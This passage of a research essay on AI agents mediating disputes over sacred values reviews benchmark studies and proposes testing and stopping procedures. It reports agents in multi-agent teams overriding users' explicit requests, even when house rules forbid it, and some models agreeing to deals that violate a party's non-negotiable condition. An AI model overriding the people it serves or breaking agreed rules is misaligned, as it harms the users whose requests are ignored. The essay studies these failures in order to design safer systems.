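Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and suggest measuring how well the final solution meets both agents' objectives. When a party holds sacred values, the training would also have to reward an agent for recognising a refusal and ending the talks respectfully.

### One shared agent or one for each principal

All of these remedies assume that each principal has its own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared that arrangement with a single agent serving everyone. It tested five recent models on 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group booking or food order. Teams with one agent per user did worse on average than the shared agent in every setting.

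In the group bookings and orders, one user made an explicit request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent honoured the request in 88% of runs, compared with 44% for a team of agents that could message one another. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Agents also overrode requests outright at least once in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, for example by removing an item a user had asked for.

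Most of the requests had reached the agent that placed the order, but too late. The message was sent in at least 94% of completed runs, but the ordering agent had it in view when it made its decision in only 47% to 67%. Software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%. In the same way, a developer's agent could sign before reading a refusal that a village's agent had already sent.

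Written procedures helped more in some settings than in others. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%. For the bookings and orders, house rules against overriding other users raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58%. Even with the rules in view, Opus 5 agents overrode a request in 73% of runs. A further objection to relying on an agreed procedure is therefore that agents may know the rule and break it anyway.

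The results favour a shared agent for coordinating tasks, but they don't show that it would resolve a conflict of values. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that allowed useful compromises. For the computing budget, they scored each group by the total value of the work it completed, which is the total-welfare rule. A shared agent could score well on that measure while neglecting the same person every time. It also has to apply some rule when principals disagree, so whoever writes its instructions settles the disagreement about values for everyone.

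It also isn't clear that current models can serve several principals evenly. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that most systems are built to satisfy one dominant user. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* is more optimistic about a neutral model, and notes that the law already governs people who owe duties to several principals at once. But a trustee can ask a court for directions and answers to it afterwards, while a village has no such assurance about a model that the developer is paying for.

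When sacred values are involved, combining a shared agent with separate ones seems better than using either alone. The shared agent could plan the roadworks, water and dates, while each principal's own agent checks every draft for excluded acts. The software would block signing until every checking agent had read and approved the final text. Silence could not count as approval, because agents in large teams often do nothing. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. If a checking agent misses its deadline, the software should leave the agreement unsigned and alert that agent's principal.

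## Testing a system before it is used

Most of the designs in the earlier sections are inferred from studies of people, so whoever builds one has to test whether it works. Tests of the model alone are a good first step because they are cheap and can't offend anyone.

### Asking models to choose

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs. The psychologists Hanselmann and Tanner had written the scenarios for a study of people. One taboo trade-off sets worker safety against higher production. In one tragic trade-off, the head of a company can afford either safer factories or less pollution. Each model completed 15 trials.

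Every model chose the sacred option in every taboo trade-off and rated those choices as comparatively easy. People find tragic choices harder than routine ones, but the models overall rated both kinds about equally hard (4.69 for tragic and 4.93 for routine, p = 0.077). GPT-4o followed the human pattern in 13 of its 15 trials, but Claude did so in only one. In tragic trade-offs, people divide roughly evenly between the options, while the models chose the first option in 52 of 60 trials. A mediator built on such a model might tell two communities that choosing between their claims is hard, then favour the same kind of claim every time.

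The models chose the sacred option in all 60 taboo trade-off trials, but this is a little less impressive because that option always came first. In routine trade-offs, where nothing sacred was at stake, they chose the first option 26 times, chose the second three times and stayed neutral in the other 31 trials. A tendency to choose the first option therefore probably can't explain the perfect score on taboo trade-offs, though it could explain some of the decisiveness in tragic trade-offs.

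Those four models date from April 2025 or earlier. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the newer GPT-5.2. The models read pairs of short descriptions, each of someone violating a moral principle such as loyalty or sanctity, and chose the morally worse violation. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C for any ranking of values to account for its choices. The models' choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets, but in only eight when the researchers required each choice to have a probability of at least 90%.

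In tests by Wasson and colleagues, swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging all the answers hid this effect and made four of the five models appear to have a neat and stable moral ranking. A tester should present every question in both orders and report the results for each order separately. The researchers did not let the models reason before answering, so the same models might be more consistent in ordinary use.

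*Value Entanglement* (2026) had models rate sentences for moral and for economic value, and found that some models conflate the two. A model that does this might treat a sacred site as merely expensive.

### Why a right answer is not restraint

A questionnaire names the two values in conflict, offers two options and ends after one reply. In a negotiation, a model has to recognize without being told that a piece of land is sacred, and take that into account through dozens of messages while working toward a deal.

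Models often break taboos that they can identify when asked directly. For *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues collected more than 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. When they asked about such taboos directly in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly. When they hid the taboos in ordinary requests, GPT-4o rated 87% of Gemini's answers offensive.

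Both language models and people show a gap between the values they state and the choices they make. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in everyday dilemmas. The correlation was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 people. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that web agents followed their users' stated values to some extent but were still highly sensitive to whatever stood out on the page. An AI negotiating over land could be similarly sensitive to a very large sum of money.

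PieArena, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built, includes the test closest to a real negotiation. In a scenario called Site Purchase, a buyer wants complete freedom to use a site, and the seller will sell only if its present use continues. Their price limits overlap, but no price can reconcile the two requirements. Two copies of each model played the buyer and the seller. Of 232 models, 149 ended all six of their negotiations without a deal, and the other 83 made at least one deal that should have been impossible.

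Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. The test counted only deals, so a buyer that insulted the seller by raising its price in every message could still pass. Some models may have passed because they were bad at closing any deal. Only 20 of the 149 went on to complete a job negotiation correctly in all six attempts. Six runs are also too few, since a model that sells the site 10% of the time would have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing. It takes 299 runs without a forbidden deal to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

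A builder can write a version about the burial site and count every offer, hint or question about price, including those that don't lead to a deal. The builder can also adapt the method of *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which varied the payment for an inconvenience, such as a longer wait, and calculated the sum at which a model would accept half the time. There should be no such sum for the burial site, but there should be one for the field next door, because a system that refuses every deal is useless to a community that wants rent. Both tests are necessary because He et al. found that training models to respect taboos tended to make them oversensitive.

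The tester should also keep pushing after each refusal. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites research in which people exploited negotiating models simply by persisting.

### Rehearsing with simulated parties

Language models can also play the community and the developer. *SoCRATES* (2026) describes an automated benchmark for AI mediators in which every disputant is a model. However, no published study appears to have checked whether simulated people react to taboo offers as real people do.

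The closest evidence is discouraging. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had run with people. The simulated responses led to the same conclusion about the average effect as the human responses in all three experiments on individuals. The researchers then checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic to see whether the same kinds of people reacted more strongly in the simulation as in the original experiments. They found six differences of this kind among the human participants. The simulation reproduced none of them and produced eleven that did not appear in the human data.

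The backfire effect is a difference of this kind, between absolutists and other people, so a simulation could correctly predict a village's average reaction and still miss the absolutists' anger. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a builder would need human data to know.

Simulated people also follow their group too closely. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that they exaggerate the distance between parties and understate the variety within each. A persona who holds the graves sacred might also reject a new road that a real villager would welcome. Using several models adds little variety, because the ten models that Huang and colleagues tested made nearly identical choices, while people's choices varied widely.

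Simulated parties may also be too trusting. People who hear a taboo proposal judge the person who made it, so a rehearsal needs simulated parties that can suspect a bad motive. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked people and models why an employee reported colleagues for misconduct. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of answers from Gemma 4 12B. In a similar story about a doctor, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also rated malicious motives lower than people did. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found the same leniency in five older models, even though they ranked the doctor's moral character as people did.

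When Wu and Shi gave the employee a grudge, malice came up in 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers. A builder could likewise write past betrayals into the simulated village's history. That would probably make the villagers suspicious of the developer's money, but the builder would have decided the result in advance.

Simulated people may also give too much weight to money. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) found in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* that three quarters of people paid 11% more to buy fruit from a farmers' market, while most of the six models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, rarely did.

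A builder could make the same mediator look like a success or a failure in rehearsal by changing the model that plays the parties. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 human disputes over the basketball jersey with 250 simulated ones from each of four models. The models expressed more anger than people did, and their anger varied less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53% of disputes.

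In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents with red lines negotiate a regulation over 15 turns. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with no agreement. When the agents kept short private notes on concessions and open issues, most negotiations succeeded. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning switched on softened their positions in 93% of runs and never followed the same path twice, yet no run produced an agreement. Someone reading a few transcripts would have seen lively bargaining and missed that every run ended the same way. Andric therefore recommends checking the whole distribution of outcomes.

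When a test simulates a real conflict, the model may also stereotype the parties. *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (Aizaz and Nguyen, 2026) found that models asked to create Palestinian characters in wartime often made them poor and focused on survival, while Israeli characters mostly remained middle-class professionals. This difference often persisted even when the models were told to avoid harmful assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) describes a simulated debate in which the agent from a minority culture drifted towards the Western majority's view. A builder could easily mistake that drift for successful mediation.

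A rehearsal with simulated parties can still reveal faults in the software. If the system offers a simulated village money for its graves, it would probably make the same offer to a real one. The simulated parties don't need to be realistic for this, and a fixed script that refuses five times in different words may work better than an improvising model. But if the simulated village accepts an offer calmly, that is very weak evidence of how real villagers would respond.

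Human data can improve a simulation. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found that, in a game about attacking protected targets, training a model on a small human sample more than halved the gap between its stated beliefs and its choices. But simulated answers may add little to human ones. When Zhu, Hu and colleagues added simulated answers to unrepresentative human samples, the estimates improved in only 41% of draws, and estimates from the human data alone were more accurate on average.

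### A trial with people

To test whether a payment backfires when an AI system proposes it, a researcher needs to recruit both absolutists and non-absolutists, then randomly assign each person to receive the system's offer with or without the payment. The 2007 study used the same design, except that its offers did not come from an AI system.

At least a week before participants see the offer, the researcher should ask them what they hold sacred, so that the offer cannot affect their answers. The researcher should then group participants by their answers and randomise separately within each group. It is better to have the system draft perhaps ten offers beforehand and to make two versions of each that differ only in the payment clause. If the system wrote a new offer for every participant, the wording would vary along with the payment.

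If anger is measured in standard deviations and each of the four cells has n people, the difference between two cell means has a standard error of √(2/n), and the difference between two such differences has a standard error of √(4/n). For a two-sided 5% test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, n must be large enough that the effect is at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

Suppose the payment raises anger by 0.25 among absolutists and lowers it by 0.25 among the others. The two effects differ by 0.5, and detecting that difference requires about 126 people per cell (0.5 = 2.8 × √(4/n)). Detecting the rise among absolutists alone requires about 251 people per arm (0.25 = 2.8 × √(2/n)).

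| What the trial should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Opposite effects of 0.25 in the two groups | 126 per cell, 504 in all |
| An effect of 0.25 among absolutists alone | 251 per arm, 502 absolutists |
| An effect of 0.125 among absolutists alone | 1,004 per arm, 2,008 absolutists |
| A change of 0.25 in the payment's effect on absolutists when they learn that AI wrote the offer | 502 per cell, 2,008 absolutists |

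The smallest trial can mislead because the two effects would also differ by 0.5 if the payment calmed non-absolutists by 0.5 and did nothing to absolutists, which is not a backfire. With 126 absolutists for each version of the offer, the trial would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a rise of 0.25 among them. A better plan is to recruit 251 absolutists and 126 others for each version, or 754 people in total. That also raises the chance of detecting the difference in effect between the groups to about 90%.

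Finding enough absolutists may be the hard part. If they make up 46% of the population, as among the Israeli settlers, the researcher must screen about 1,100 people to find 502. If they make up 14%, the share who held Iran's nuclear energy programme sacred, the researcher must screen about 3,600. People in the same village will also discuss the offers, so the researcher may have to give everyone in a village the same version. Because neighbours tend to answer alike, this requires a larger sample. With 20 participants per village and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, the sample must be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large.

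Simulations are a poor guide to the size of an effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews two large comparisons in which models' predictions correlated with human results at about 0.85 and 0.5 but overestimated the effects. A researcher who planned a study around a simulated effect of 0.5 would recruit 63 people per arm. If the true effect were 0.25, the study would have only a 29% chance of detecting it.

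A statistically nonsignificant result does not prove that an offer is harmless. The researcher should decide before the test how much extra anger would rule out the offer. If the limit is 0.25 standard deviations and the payment has no effect on anger, a test with 251 absolutists per arm has an 80% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that excludes an increase that large.

A village with 300 adults has too few people for this trial. A builder can instead run it among people in comparable disputes before releasing the system, but should not treat the result as a prediction about any one village.

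### What to measure

An agreement rate, like the one in Hale and Gratch's jersey experiment, would count a deal signed by a resentful delegate as a success. A trial should include outcomes that could reveal the resentment:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Anger | Ratings of anger and disgust straight after the offer, reported separately for absolutists |
| Later support | The same question about the deal two weeks later, after participants read a critic who calls it a betrayal |
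| Perceived respect | Whether participants think the proposal treats their people as equals |
| Durability | In real agreements, broken terms, reopened disputes and leaders who disown the deal within a year |
| Change in values | What participants hold sacred before the conversation, straight afterwards and two weeks later |

A survey about a hypothetical deal cannot measure whether the deal would last. The critic's message partly makes up for this, because a real deal would have to survive such attacks.

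The last row is there because talking with a model can change what people value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that discussing a dilemma with a model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, even though the model had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any value. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a model that favoured moral rules scored about 0.77 standard deviations higher on rule-based judgment than a control group. Those who talked to a model that favoured good consequences scored 0.67 higher on judging by consequences.

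Participants in a trial about sacred values should receive a flat fee, because a bonus for reaching a deal would be another taboo offer. Hale and Gratch gave participants a bonus for achieving the goals they had ranked highest, which makes sense when the subject is refunds.

### When to stop a live process

No study has established thresholds for stopping an AI mediation over a sacred value. These signs follow from the research on taboo trade-offs and from the failures of current systems:

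| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone describes a proposal as a bribe, a sale or an insult | Stop all automated messages, and have a person ask privately what caused offence |
| The system attaches a benefit to a protected item, or raises an excluded act again | Stop, withdraw the proposal and correct the fault before resuming |
| A party's members start a petition or public pledge against the talks | Pause, and ask the delegates whether they still have a mandate |
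| Angry messages follow one another with no new information | Pause joint messages and meet each side separately |
| Someone makes a threat, or private answers leak | End the session and protect the people at risk |

Anger is hard to judge across cultures. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) contains thousands of role-played disputes with participants from more than 75 countries. A first analysis of them supports the theory that expressions of anger lead to escalation, but also shows that cultures express emotion differently. An anger-detection threshold set using American customers might miss a delegation that shows anger by going quiet. Each side should therefore name a person who can stop the process at any time, whatever the software has detected.

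After a stop, the system should not resume by itself. A person should explain what happened and ask both sides whether they want to continue.

### Limits on testing insulting offers

This kind of trial shows some people an offer that the researcher expects to anger them. The harm may outlast the session, and a hypothetical offer of payment can start a rumour that someone really means to buy the graves. No one should run such a trial on the parties to a live negotiation, or in a place where taking part could expose people to reprisals.

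Elsewhere, participants should know before they agree that some proposals may offend them, even if the researcher doesn't say which. They should be able to skip any question and leave with full payment. Huang and colleagues let participants skip up to three of their everyday dilemmas, which is too few for questions about graves or holy places. Afterwards, the researcher should explain that the offer was invented and that nobody is considering it. An ethics board should review the plan with community members who can reject particular wordings. Together they should decide who may see the results, because a developer could use them to find the payment that provokes the least resistance.

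The researcher should use the mildest offer that can answer the question and discard drafts that failed in rehearsal. A stopping rule should end the trial early if distress is greater than expected.

Developers often don't need to test insulting offers. A builder who has decided never to attach payments to sacred issues can test whether the software follows that rule and whether people feel respected by the offers it does make. An experiment with insulting offers is easier to justify when someone intends to let a system make them, or when the result would change the behavior of many systems.
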